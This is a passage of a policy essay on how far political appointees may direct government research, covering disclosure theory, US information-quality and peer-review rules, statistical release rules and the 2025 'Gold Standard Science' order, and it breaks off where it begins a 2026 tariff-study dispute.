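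Hugh Heclo, another political scientist, defined "neutral competence" in 1975 in a way that partly supports both men. A neutral civil servant gives cooperation and "best independent judgment of the issues to partisan bosses", and must be uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors (quoted in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, 2023). Cooperation covers the choice of questions and the use of the answers, where Finer's argument is strong, while independent judgement covers the method and the finding.

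Heclo had in mind the Bureau of the Budget, which Franklin Roosevelt moved into the new Executive Office of the President in 1939. According to the Miller Center's *'The instruments with which to work'*, Roosevelt made sure that career staff, not appointees, dominated it. The bureau grew from barely 40 professional staff in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 after a decade in the Executive Office. Pfiffner recounts in *OMB* that the committee that recommended the move assumed strong executive leadership was essential to democratic government. Neutral staff were supposed to make the president stronger by telling him things that loyalists might not.

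### Why expert staff are rarely neutral

Gailmard and Patty doubt that neutral competence can last, because expertise takes time and effort to acquire and much of it, such as detailed knowledge of an agency's data and rules, is of little use in other jobs. An official who spends years learning these things may lose her post or see someone use her knowledge for a policy she dislikes. If she expects either, she may not bother to learn them.

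Their model has a legislature and an official, and it runs for two periods. Some officials, called "zealots", care about policy, and others, called "slackers", care only about pay. In each period the legislature decides how far the official may move policy. In the first period, the official decides whether to make the effort to learn what a policy will do. She then sets the policy and decides whether to stay for the second period, although jobs elsewhere pay better and she may lose her job even if she chooses to stay.

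A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the bargain. Suppose an agency sets a pollution limit without any research, and the limit is equally likely to be 10 units too strict or 10 units too lax for the legislature. The official wants a limit 3 units stricter than the legislature does. If she learns which way the limit is off and may adjust it by up to 10 units either way, she fully corrects a limit that is too lax. She loosens a limit that is too strict by only 7 units, because that puts it where she wants it. The legislature now misses its target by 1.5 units on average instead of 10, so it gains from giving her some discretion even though she uses part of it to get the limit she prefers.

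The official also gains. The outcome is now 1.5 units on average from what she wants, compared with 10 before, so her expertise is worth 8.5 units to her in each period. Suppose she loses 12 units by learning and 2 units in pay by staying in government. Using the expertise for only one period doesn't justify learning. If her successor would know nothing, learning is worthwhile only if her chance of keeping the job is above about 54 percent. Below that, she doesn't learn, and the legislature again misses its target by 10 units.

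In the full model, slackers never become experts, because they don't care about policy influence and expertise brings them no extra pay. Zealots become experts and stay only if they expect both some control over policy and reasonable job security. The legislature must therefore choose between experts with their own policy views, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", and non-experts. It sometimes prefers non-experts, for instance when the work involves little uncertainty or the zealots' views are very far from its own.

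A supporter of political direction can cite this result as a reason to expect career experts to hold strong views. But the result also implies that an administration that responds by making their jobs less secure should expect fewer experts rather than more neutral ones. The Schedule Policy/Career rule removes job protections, which lowers the probability that matters in the example.

Gailmard and Patty's model leaves out some reasons people learn a subject, such as interest or the respect of their profession. More importantly for researchers, the officials in it want influence over policy, and it does not treat findings separately. A scientist who mainly wants her results to reach the public might accept low pay and no say over policy if the agency guaranteed that it would publish them. An elected government would give up less by offering that guarantee than by handing over part of a policy.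 This extends Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, but they do not show it.

Governments also find it hard to make such a promise credible, because politicians cannot sign an enforceable contract not to meddle. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) build a related model around this problem and find that well-designed pay and promotion rules can partly make up for it. In *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020), moderates are the most likely to leave when a president imposes policy from the centre, while more extreme staff may wait for the next president. If that is right, heavy direction could leave an agency with more partisans than it had before.

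These are theories, and some historical evidence supports the other side. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how Uhler, a real expert, rose to the top of the federal Steamboat Inspection Service at the height of the patronage era, while politicians filled the Post Office with loyalists. One service does not establish a pattern, but it shows that political appointment and expertise can coexist, which seems most likely where mistakes are as visible as a boiler explosion.

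### How well appointees connect staff to voters

Terry Moe's 1985 essay "The Politicized Presidency" is still the best-known account of why presidents want appointees in charge. Voters hold a president responsible for the performance of the whole government, most of which he inherits and cannot easily redesign. Lewis (2009) summarises Moe as arguing that presidents respond by bringing decisions into the White House and placing their own people in the agencies. Moe doubted that career employees would follow presidential direction closely enough.

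Moe explains presidents' behaviour well, but a president's incentives can differ from voters' interests. A president whom voters judge on jobs has reason to want both better economic policy and better-looking job figures. Appointees who pursue better policy connect staff to voters, but those who pursue better-looking figures deprive voters of the facts they need to judge the president. The early Budget Bureau is also an awkward case for Moe, because its mostly career staff were responsive to both Roosevelt and Truman while keeping their independent judgement.

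Appointees do link voters to agencies, but the link is weak. Voters choose a president on many issues, and few have a view on toxicology. The Senate confirms only about a third of appointees. Congress is also elected, so an appointee who cancels a study required by law, such as the National Climate Assessment, does not clearly have a stronger democratic claim than Congress. Presidents also do not necessarily choose appointees for their judgement about evidence. Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues that they pick Senate-confirmed managers mainly for their management skills.

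The link also depends on the public knowing who decided. In July 2026 the Republican chairman of the House science committee asked Kratsios how proposed changes to grant rules would restore accountability "instead of deferring to a political ideology or an unelected bureaucracy". Democrats at the same hearing asked who was choosing projects at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research and had been without a director since April 2025. Kratsios said the White House "is not involved" in which proposals get funding. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026) also quotes a Democratic member, George Whitesides: "Someone's making decisions". Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Vision for Science is a Golden Age for Corporations* complained that Kratsios had denied both knowledge of and responsibility for what agencies did.

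The hearing concerned grants, but the same difficulty arises with agency staff. If appointees' authority comes from answering to voters, they have to take public responsibility for their decisions. An unsigned instruction to drop a study has less democratic authority than a signed one, even if the same appointee gave both.

Political control can also reduce the advice that reaches the appointee. A writer in The Spectator (1941) described a senior civil servant, "Sir Charles", who took care not to send his minister any suggestion that would conflict with the minister's views, so to an outsider the two always seemed to agree. Sir Charles was not defying his minister, but the minister was making decisions without part of the advice, and voters could hardly hold him responsible for ignoring a warning he never received.

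### Why findings are different

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that appointees should control how government uses its power. Research staff exercise very little of that power. A Federal Trade Commission lawyer can sue a company, but a government economist who estimates unemployment cannot make anyone do anything. She influences policy because people believe her estimate, in the same way a professor or journalist might.

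A defender of political direction can answer that the economist, unlike the professor, speaks in the government's name and uses its money and confidential data. This is true and gives appointees a say over what carries the agency's name. They can require a disclaimer on a staff paper or decline to adopt its recommendation. But it doesn't follow that they may change the numbers in a paper that carries the agency's name.

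The main objection to the argument is that authority over questions and decisions does not extend to findings. An appointee who wants a different figure needs better evidence, which an election does not provide. Stalin's government claimed authority over findings in 1948, when it made the views of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko official doctrine. Lysenko rejected genetics, and Soviet biology suffered for decades. Saey (2026), in *Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science*, cites him in discussing proposed federal rules that would give appointees more say over American science. The comparison is a stretch if the rules cover only which projects get money, but it is a fair warning if they extend to researchers' conclusions.

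Altering findings also undermines the first premise. Voters use official figures on jobs, prices, crime and disease to judge the government. If government appointees can rewrite those figures, the government becomes less accountable to voters.

Kratsios might not disagree. He claims a right to direct the research "enterprise", but in the passages Taylor quotes he does not claim a right to change results. According to Good Morning America, Kelvin Droegemeier, one of Trump's science advisers in the first term, promised to keep government research free of political influence. A person could hold both positions without contradiction. The dispute is about enforcement. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner wrote in *Fool's gold* (2025) that the order "officially empowers political appointees to override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". Taylor notes that Kratsios did not respond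 directly to this criticism.

At least one agency under the same administration was moving the other way. The National Institutes of Health said in 2025 that it was exploring a clearance process in which reviewers would no longer approve the scientific content of staff papers and would check only whether they complied with policy and regulations. Daniel (2025), in *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, reports this and a letter from 484 of the agency's staff accusing the administration of applying academic freedom selectively.

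### How questions and assumptions shape findings

A serious reply is that research does not divide neatly into a political question and a neutral answer, because whoever chooses the question and the assumptions has already influenced the result. If so, a rule that protects only findings protects much less than it seems to, and critics who accept political control over questions have conceded more than they realise.

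The US government's central estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, was below $10 under Trump's first administration. In 2023 the EPA put it at about $190. Nobody had to falsify a calculation to get either estimate. Much of the difference came from two choices: the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, and it gave less weight to damage in the distant future. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, $100 of damage 50 years from now is worth $37 today. At 7 percent, one of the rates the Trump administration used, it is worth about $3.

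Whether an American regulator should count harm to foreigners is a moral and political question, and an elected government has a good claim to answer it. It is harder to say who should set the discount rate, because the choice combines a moral view about future people with evidence on interest rates and growth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Envisioning Federal Scientific Integrity as a Tool to Protect Democracy* warns that interference is easiest in cases like this, where the public can't tell scientific decisions from political ones.

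The reply is right that assumptions matter, but choosing an assumption still differs from changing the answer. An appointee may choose an assumption about values if the report names the choice and shows the result under the main alternatives. A reader who thinks foreigners should count can then find the larger figure. If the appointee changes the answer itself, the reader cannot recover the original. The test is whether an outsider could use the published report to undo the political choice.

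Some people would not let appointees choose the research questions either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists advance fastest when each one picks his own problem and adjusts to what the others have found. He thought that putting them under a single authority would reduce their joint effectiveness to that of the person directing them. The think tank ITIF takes nearly the opposite view in *US Science Policy at a Crossroads* (2025). It urges American scientists to align their work explicitly with national priorities, above all competition with China, and expects more budget cuts if they refuse.

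Polanyi's argument is strongest for basic research, where nobody knows in advance which problem will yield results, and weaker for an agency that needs to know by next spring whether a pesticide is safe. Even in such an agency, it is a good reason to let staff follow up a surprising result without asking permission each time.

### What the public loses when appointees alter or withhold

Altering a finding and withholding it both keep the public from learning it, but they do different damage. Suppose a safety agency is responsible for 1,000 products, 200 of them hazardous. Its test flags 90 percent of the hazardous products and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. If staff test everything, they flag 180 hazardous products and 80 safe ones, and they give clean reports to 20 hazardous and 720 safe ones.

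A buyer who has seen no report should assume a 20 percent chance that a product is hazardous. The table shows how the appointee's conduct changes that estimate for a buyer who knows both that conduct and the accuracy of the test.

| What the appointee does | What the buyer sees | Products | Hazardous | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every report | Clean report | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Releases every report | Flag | 260 | 180 | 69% |
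| Rewrites a random half of the flags as clean | Clean report | 870 | 110 | 12.6% |
| Rewrites every flag as clean | Clean report | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Withholds flags, and staff tested every product | No report | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| Withholds flags, and staff tested only a random half | No report | 630 | 190 | 30% |
| Withholds every report | No report | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Altering some reports makes the unaltered ones less useful to buyers. If the appointee rewrites half the flags as clean reports, the 740 products that passed are mixed with 130 that did not, and a buyer can't tell them apart. A buyer who refuses anything with more than a 10 percent risk will then refuse all 870, including 720 safe products whose clean reports were genuine. Rewriting just one flag in ten raises the risk that a product with a clean report is unsafe from 2.7 to 5 percent.

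A buyer who does not know about the rewriting is worse off. He still believes the risk is 2.7 percent, so he buys all 870 products and gets 110 hazardous ones instead of 20. When the appointee rewrites every flag, the agency's reports contain no information, and only a buyer who knows this avoids being misled.

In both cases where the appointee withholds only the flags, the released reports remain trustworthy, and a product with a clean report still carries a 2.7 percent risk. The buyer loses information about products with no report, and how much he loses depends on what he knows about the testing. If he knows that staff tested everything, he can learn as much from a missing report as from a flag. If staff tested only half the products, the 130 flagged ones are mixed with 500 that nobody tested, and a product with no report carries only a 30 percent risk. If they tested a tenth, the risk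 would be about 21 percent, almost what the buyer believed before he looked.

This separation depends on having one report per product. If staff test the same product twice, and the test flags it once and passes it once, the results cancel and the risk returns to 20 percent, provided the errors are independent. If an appointee then releases only the clean report, unaltered, a buyer who doesn't know about the other test will put the risk at 2.7 percent. Releasing only some of the studies on a question therefore misleads people much as altering a report does.

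The numbers also help distinguish an appointee's legitimate say over method from interference. She might ask staff to use a stricter test because she thinks missing a hazard is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the stricter test flags 95 percent of hazardous products and 30 percent of safe ones. A flagged product would then have a 44 percent chance of being hazardous, and a product with a clean report would have a 1.8 percent chance. The choice of test reflects her values, but if the agency publishes the new error rates, buyers can interpret the reports correctly.

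### When silence gives bad news away

Economists worked out the logic of missing reports by studying sellers. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove the quality of his product at no cost will often have to reveal it, even if it is poor. If ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, and buyers assume that a silent seller has average quality, 5.5, every seller above that will speak up. The silent sellers now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 speak up too. This continues until only the seller with quality 1 is silent, and buyers can infer that his product is the worst.

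The result needs strong conditions. Sellers must be unable to lie, buyers must know that the sellers have the information, and buyers must be suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news. In an agency, the first condition means that nobody can alter a report, which is another reason to guard hardest against alteration. An appointee who hides a bad report then still reveals something by hiding it.

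Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the second condition fails, a manager with bad news can keep quiet. Investors often don't know whether a company's managers have learned anything worth disclosing, so they take a silent manager for one of the many who have no news. The same applies to the half-tested products in the table and to most government studies, because outsiders seldom know what an agency has under way.

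People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, people who received no information were not sceptical enough about why they had received none. Readers of government reports have less time and more to read, so they may well be even less sceptical.

Publishing a list of studies when they start would restore much of the pressure to release reports. It would turn the 30 percent case back into the 69 percent case, because buyers could see which products the agency had tested without releasing a report. An appointee could avoid that pressure by withholding every report, which reveals nothing about any particular product. She might have good reasons, such as keeping secret the weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Withholding everything would spare the government the embarrassment of the flags, but the government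 would also lose the benefit of the clean reports, which it keeps under selective secrecy.

She could also decline to order the tests. Buyers would again face a 20 percent risk, but nobody would have altered or withheld anything, and the decision would fall within an appointee's ordinary authority over what an agency studies. A guarantee that covers only findings can't prevent this. If the public needs a figure regardless of what the current government prefers, legislators have to require the agency to collect it and give it the money to do so.

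## Which publication standards agency research must meet

An appointee who blocks a study for falling short of a standard must be able to cite one, and American agencies have had written standards since 2002. Before an agency releases a finding that is likely to influence an important decision, specialists who had no part in the work must usually review it. The agency must also explain its data and methods well enough for others to repeat the analysis. Routine statistics follow separate rules, and papers that staff publish under their own names, with a disclaimer, are exempt from most of the requirements. The law therefore holds much policy research to professional standards, but almost nobody outside the executive branch can enforce them.

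### The Information Quality Act

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a brief provision in a spending bill and left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's 2002 guidelines apply to almost any fact or figure that an agency distributes to the public, but not to press releases or clearly labelled opinions. The information must be useful to its intended readers, safe from tampering, and "objective", which means accurate, reliable and unbiased in substance and presentation.

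Influential scientific information must also be reproducible, meaning that someone who applies the same methods to the same data should get about the same result. A reproducible result can still be wrong. An outsider could repeat the speed-limit ministry's calculation with its crash counts and get the same 15 percent, but the figure would be wrong if the comparison roads were a poor match. Agencies may keep data secret to protect privacy or trade secrets, but they must then run especially rigorous checks on whether the result holds when the analysis changes. In every case, they must disclose their data sources, methods and assumptions.

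According to *Information Quality Act*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies federal procedure, the guidelines let agencies presume that results are objective if they have been through formal, independent, external peer review. A challenger can still try to persuade the agency otherwise. Under the Act, anyone affected by a piece of information can submit a request for correction and can appeal if the agency refuses.

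In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a memorandum he issued as acting director of OMB, Vought (2019) complained that agencies often took a year or more to reply to requests for correction. He set a limit of 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer, and told agencies to answer every technical argument without debating policy. People who handled the original request may not decide the appeal. Agencies must also show their draft replies to OMB, a White House office, before sending them to the challenger. NIST (2019), the agency that now houses the US centre for testing AI models, committed to the new rules. But in January 2020 the Competitive Enterprise Institute complained in its *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) that two agencies had not followed them when answering its own requests.

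Few people use the procedure. Agencies received about 35 substantive requests in its first year and hundreds in two decades. OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000*, which covers 2003 to 2023, reports that the large regulatory agencies received a high proportion of the requests and that no professional society filed one between 2019 and 2023. Individual scientists may have filed requests in those years, but professional societies are better placed to judge a technical dispute.

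An agency that refuses to correct an error answers only to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), because every court challenge has failed. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed a case the salt industry brought over government advice on sodium and blood pressure, and held that the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. Later plaintiffs lost on other grounds.

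### The peer review bulletin

OMB made peer review compulsory for influential scientific information in December 2004 and published the rules a month later as the *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005). Reviewers judge the methods and whether the conclusions follow from the analysis. The agency must tell them not to review policy, which under OMB's rules includes how much precaution an analysis uses. Their reviews are advisory, and agency officials decide what to release.

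The bulletin sets two tiers of review, one ordinary and one strict. The ordinary tier covers all influential scientific information. The agency chooses the form of review, which can be a few letters from experts. It must publish the reviewers' names and their report, but need not reveal who made which comment.

The strict tier covers "highly influential" scientific assessments, which are reports that weigh a whole body of evidence. An assessment qualifies if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if several agencies have a significant interest in it. The agency's regular scientists can't review these reports. The agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data and models, publish a written reply to the reviewers' report and, where feasible, invite public comment on the draft.

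If the roads ministry were an American agency, it would first have to decide whether its crash finding was influential. Vought suggests asking whether officials could easily reach the same decision without it. If they would lower the limit anyway to save fuel, the finding needs no review, however many drivers the decision affects. If the 15 percent figure is their main reason, the ordinary tier applies. Suppose the staff then combine their trial with foreign studies in one report, and the new limit would add 40 million hours a year to drivers' journeys. At $15 an hour, the impact would be $600 million a year, so the report would fall into the strict tier.

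*OMB’s Second Draft of Peer Review Bulletin Creates New Problems* (2004), from the consumer group Public Citizen, credits opposition from scientists with making OMB drop an attempt at "overt political control" over the release of health and safety information. The group thought the revised draft still left openings for political and industry influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* points out that OMB kept significant authority to decide what is highly influential and to approve alternative procedures.

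The exemptions from review are broad, covering some national security and foreign affairs information, urgent health and safety findings, and decisions on individual permits. Routine statistics such as the unemployment rate are also exempt, as is financial information, including information from agencies concerned with interest rates and banking. This probably covers the Federal Reserve's forecasts. An agency head can also waive or postpone review for a "compelling rationale". Nobody can sue over a breach of the rules.

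Another reason most staff papers fall outside the bulletin is that it applies only to findings that represent an agency's official view. A government scientist can therefore publish her own research without this review if she adds a disclaimer, as New York Fed economists did in their 2026 study of tariffs. The disclaimer keeps readers from assuming that the agency endorses the paper, and she doesn't need that endorsement to publish, but she is not exempt from clearance.

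The bulletin also makes withholding reports a little harder, because each agency must post a list of the influential reports it is planning, with a review plan for each, and update it at least every six months. But an agency lists only what it classifies as influential, and by Vought's account only some agencies had robust peer review 15 years after the bulletin. His memorandum calls for a second review if influential information changes significantly after the first, which makes it harder to quietly rewrite a reviewed conclusion. The Biden administration kept these requirements and explained them to agencies in OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023).

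### Official statistics and release dates

Peer review would take too long for a monthly unemployment rate, so statistical agencies rely on rules about independence and timing. OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, from 2014, requires them to produce relevant and timely information, do credible and accurate work, be objective, and protect the confidentiality of the people and firms that supply data. Congress wrote these four responsibilities into law in 2018. The directive also requires departments to let their statistical agencies decide what to collect, which methods to use, and when and how to publish.

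A 1985 directive on the main economic indicators requires agencies to announce release dates in advance and bars officials elsewhere in the executive branch from commenting in public until a set time after the figures appear. These rules protect the figures more thoroughly than the bulletin protects a scientific report. They don't cover the job security of the people who apply them, and the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had no defence under them when President Trump dismissed her in 2025.

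Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, which the UK Statistics Authority issues under a 2007 Act, is more explicit about who controls the timing. A department's chief statistician has sole authority over methods and over the content and date of each release. Departments publish a release calendar 12 months ahead and, where they can, give the exact date at least four weeks in advance. Ministers may see some figures up to 24 hours early, but the Office for National Statistics stopped giving outsiders early access to its own figures in 2017. The Authority's main sanction is public criticism, as when its chair rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, in 2017 for misusing official figures on Britain's payments to the European Union.

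Other government research has a looser rule. Under the publication protocol of Government Social Research, the civil service's professional body for social researchers, departments should publish the research they produce, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version, and keep its release separate from ministers' announcements about it. But a deadline gives a minister's office more control over timing than a date fixed in advance. The office can prolong the argument over the final version, or choose a day within the 12 weeks when the press is busy with other news.

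Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, investigated delayed publication for the charity Sense about Science in 2016. He found that several departments could not say how much research they had commissioned, so nobody could tell what was missing. He recommended a public register. The American bulletin requires a list of planned reports but sets no deadline for releasing them, while the British protocol sets a deadline but does not require a list. If an agency had both, its studies would be much less likely to go missing.

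### What the 2025 order requires

President Trump's Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (23 May 2025), adds new duties to these rules. It begins with complaints, some of them well founded. It cites school-reopening guidance that the CDC issued during the pandemic after taking edits from a teachers' union, and a fisheries agency's reliance on a worst-case forecast for right whales that the agency itself thought was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court had already overturned the agency's opinion for that reason.

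"Gold Standard Science", as the order defines it, has nine attributes:

1. reproducible
2. transparent
3. communicative of error and uncertainty
4. collaborative and interdisciplinary
5. skeptical of its findings and assumptions
6. structured for falsifiability of hypotheses
7. subject to unbiased peer review
8. accepting of negative results as positive outcomes
9. without conflicts of interest

Few scientists would object to any of these attributes as an aim, but they vary in usefulness as tests of a particular piece of work. A price index has no hypothesis to falsify, for example, and a statistician working alone can get correct results. The order does not rank the attributes or state how many a study must have, so officials could find fault with almost any study they opposed or excuse almost any they favored.

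The executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" requires agencies to release the data, analyses and conclusions behind influential scientific information, along with the models and their source code, unless the law or policies on national security, personal data or business secrets prevent it. Staff may no longer withhold these models under the freedom of information law's exemption for internal documents unless the agency head authorises it in writing. Staff must also report uncertainty and be open about how likely their assumptions are. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *"Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*, considers these disclosure rules consistent with the approach of earlier administrations.

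Read literally, the release duty covers conclusions as well as data, so it would also forbid an appointee to withhold an influential finding. The ban on falsification covers appointees too, since the order applies to everyone who communicates scientific information. But agencies only have to release what is "practicable", they decide what counts as influential, and the order gives outsiders no right to sue.

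One clause of the order treats a policy choice as a scientific error. It says staff should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. The likelihood of an assumption can be a technical question, but the right amount of precaution depends on how bad it would be to miss a danger, which is why OMB told peer reviewers in 2005 to leave that judgement to the government. A toxicologist who chooses a cautious safety margin could therefore be accused of breaking a scientific rule.

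Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a political member of the Senior Executive Service, to run the process for judging alleged violations. This official can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline. The order allows but does not require the appointee to consult officials with scientific expertise when designing the process. It also makes this process the only one for handling violations unless another law provides otherwise. An appointee will therefore oversee the case even when a scientist accuses another appointee of falsifying her results.

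The order also requires agencies to review their actions from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025, the whole of the Biden presidency, and bring them into line with the new rules. It does not require the same review of work from Trump's first term, but a technical standard should not depend on who was in office. New governments often re-examine their predecessors' decisions, and the administration could argue that it was correcting recent errors.

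The order's exception for national security is wider than the bulletin's. Under the bulletin, an agency can skip peer review of some security information only where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. The order applies to military, foreign affairs, national security and homeland security work only to the extent the agency head decides, "in his or her sole and exclusive discretion". An agency head could therefore exempt a security-related AI evaluation from all of the order's requirements without showing that openness would cause harm.

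### The order after a year

Agencies began publishing their implementation plans in August 2025, and Daniel found that they mostly promised to continue or expand existing policies. In its plan, the National Science Foundation called for "cultural change" so that scientists would value null results. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed this, arguing that scientific cultures resist change and that the order offers a way forward. Maryam Zaringhalam, who worked in the White House science office under Biden, thought the plans undermined the idea that anything needed restoring.

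Zaringhalam also accused the administration of breaking its own standard when the Energy Department released a report in July 2025 without what she considered a regular peer review. The report concluded that greenhouse gas emissions do less damage than most scientists believe. The department asked the public for comments, but under the 2005 bulletin public comment is no substitute for review by qualified, impartial specialists, and a controversial assessment like this would normally belong in the strict tier.

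Critics had more objections by the first anniversary. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) compared agencies' current integrity policies with archived copies. In January 2025, the policies at NOAA, NIST and the National Science Foundation all provided for a scientific integrity officer, whose tenure did not depend on any one administration. The order restored first-term policies at NOAA and NIST that are vague about who enforces them, and the foundation's current policy does not mention anyone who enforces it. The Transportation Department, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health had removed their policies from the usual web addresses. They may still apply those policies, but staff with a complaint would struggle to find out whether they do.

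Barbati-Dajches also cites the group's count of "attacks on science", which had reached 327 when Trump signed the order and had risen by a further 247 at the end of April 2026. If the count began with his second term, it rose by about 80 a month before the order and 22 a month after. The count therefore does not show that the order increased interference, although it would miss any interference that never became public. The evidence about missing officers and policies is stronger, because anyone can check it.

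Disclosure has won many more votes than limits on appointees, and supporters can point to wide agreement on its aim. In February 2026, the House of Representatives voted 362 to 1 for a bill on the quality of influential information and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*. The aim is to make agencies base rules and guidance on the best reasonably available information, according to the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access*. A Democratic senator introduced a separate bill in 2026, the Scientific Integrity Act, which would make it illegal to suppress findings.

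### Peer review of grants

In May 2026 OMB, again under Vought, proposed new rules for the grants that pay for research outside government. Under the proposal, peer review, long the main basis for choosing projects, "remains advisory and does not replace agency discretion" (Vergano 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Senior appointees would have to check every award against the President's priorities, and agencies could end grants at their own discretion. Peer review has always been formally advisory, so the larger change is that appointees would review each project individually.

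The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) presents the proposal as the next step after the 2025 order, but acknowledges that merit review has become slow and averse to risk. Having appointees decide each award would do little to speed it up. The matter was still unsettled by late 2026, and the news service that published Daniel's article listed White House control over science grants among the decisions awaiting Congress in its session after the November elections.

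The proposal could also weaken the review of agencies' own research. The 2005 bulletin lets university scientists with government grants review an agency's work, on the reasoning that competitive, peer-reviewed awards give the agency little influence over them. If an appointee can refuse or end a scientist's grant because it does not suit the President's priorities, that scientist has a reason to be careful when reviewing the appointee's agency.

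### Whether journal standards suit policy work

Academic journals are often too slow for agency research, because papers commonly take more than a year to get through review and into print. Some defenders of agency research would like all of it to appear there, where outside editors decide what is published. Suppose a study finds that a lower speed limit would prevent 1,500 injury crashes a year. If the finding is right, waiting a year for a journal means 1,500 preventable crashes, while waiting six weeks for a review by outside specialists means about 170.

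Confidentiality is another obstacle. Many journals expect authors to share data, but health agencies use patient records and statistical agencies promise secrecy to the firms they survey. The same problem arises if the government demands public data. An EPA rule from Trump's first term would have limited the agency's use of studies whose data were not public, excluding much research on air pollution and health because it relies on medical records. A court struck down the rule, but Barbati-Dajches fears that the 2025 order makes a similar one easier to defend. Vought proposed a better approach in 2019, in which agencies would release data with the identifying details removed and let approved researchers analyse the full records in a secure setting.

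Journals also prefer new and striking results, but agencies often need unremarkable ones. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter to raise the number of people who take up a benefit. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average. In all the trials that two large American nudge units had run for government agencies, published or not, the average was 1.4 points. A minister who relied on the journals would therefore have expected about six times the benefit that government trials delivered. DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the gap.

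Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gave a more general reason in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She distinguished research science, which universities do to produce original results, from regulatory science, which supports decisions. Regulatory scientists fill gaps in knowledge, combine existing studies and make predictions. They work to legal deadlines, often leave their studies unpublished, and answer to legislators, courts and the press as well as to other scientists. They may have to estimate what a small dose of a chemical does to people from what a large dose does to rats. Specialists disagree about how to do this, so peer reviewers cannot certify the answer as they might a routine measurement. Jasanoff argued that expert panels work partly by negotiating where science stops and policy begins.

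However, the government's name gives research authority, so people who would ignore an unreviewed paper by an unknown professor may change what they eat, sell or invest in when an agency releases the same result. In 1978 two American agencies publicised a study suggesting that nitrite, a preservative in bacon and other cured meat, caused cancer in rats, and began considering a phase-out. Pathologists then re-examined the tissue samples and disagreed with many of the diagnoses, and in 1980 the agencies dropped the idea. Review before the announcement would have caused everyone less trouble, including the scientists.

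Peer review alone misses many errors, however. In an experiment published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers papers containing nine deliberate major errors, and the reviewers found fewer than three on average. Releasing data and code often improves quality more than journal review does, because people who can rerun the analysis have a better chance of catching mistakes.

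Jasanoff's argument explains why reviewers will disagree about a risk estimate, so it is a reason to publish their disagreement rather than to lower the standards for policy work. An agency can defend a rough estimate if it states the uncertainty.

### Meeting a standard without a journal

Government research should meet professional publication standards in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, but it need not appear in a journal. OMB's 2005 peer review bulletin also separates those standards from journal publication. It does not treat publication in a refereed journal as sufficient by itself, because journals vary in rigour and their reviewers may never have considered the question that matters for policy. Journal reviewers often don't see the underlying data, but reviewers in the bulletin's strict tier must receive enough information to understand how the agency reached its findings.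 An agency can ask the National Academy of Sciences to review a draft, or pay a professional society to choose the reviewers so that nobody in the agency picks friendly ones.

The speed-limit staff could meet such a standard in a few months. Before the trial, they would publish their plan, including the rule for matching the comparison roads and the date by which they will report. When the trial ends, three outside statisticians would receive the data and code and have six weeks to look for errors. The ministry would then release the study on the promised date, with the reviewers' report and its reply. If the appointee still thinks the comparison roads were a poor match, she can give her reasons in that reply under her own name, and the reviewers can check them against the matching rule.

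## Telling a technical objection from a political one

The roads ministry can settle its appointee's objection because it published its matching rule before the trial. Appointees more often object in a television interview, a presidential order or a private email, with no prior written standard for what counts as a fault. Some of these objections are right. A February 2026 dispute over a tariff study is unusually easy to examine because the method is public and the official who attacked it is an economist who once worked at the Federal Reserve.

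### Who pays the 2025 tariffs

The importing company pays a tariff to customs, but the exporter can share the cost by cutting its price. President Trump wrote in January 2026 that the burden had "fallen overwhelmingly on foreign producers and middlemen" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Top Trump advisor furious about true cost of tariffs being revealed*). On 12 February, Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, a post on the New York Fed's research blog, that nearly 90 percent of the burden had fallen on American firms and consumers.

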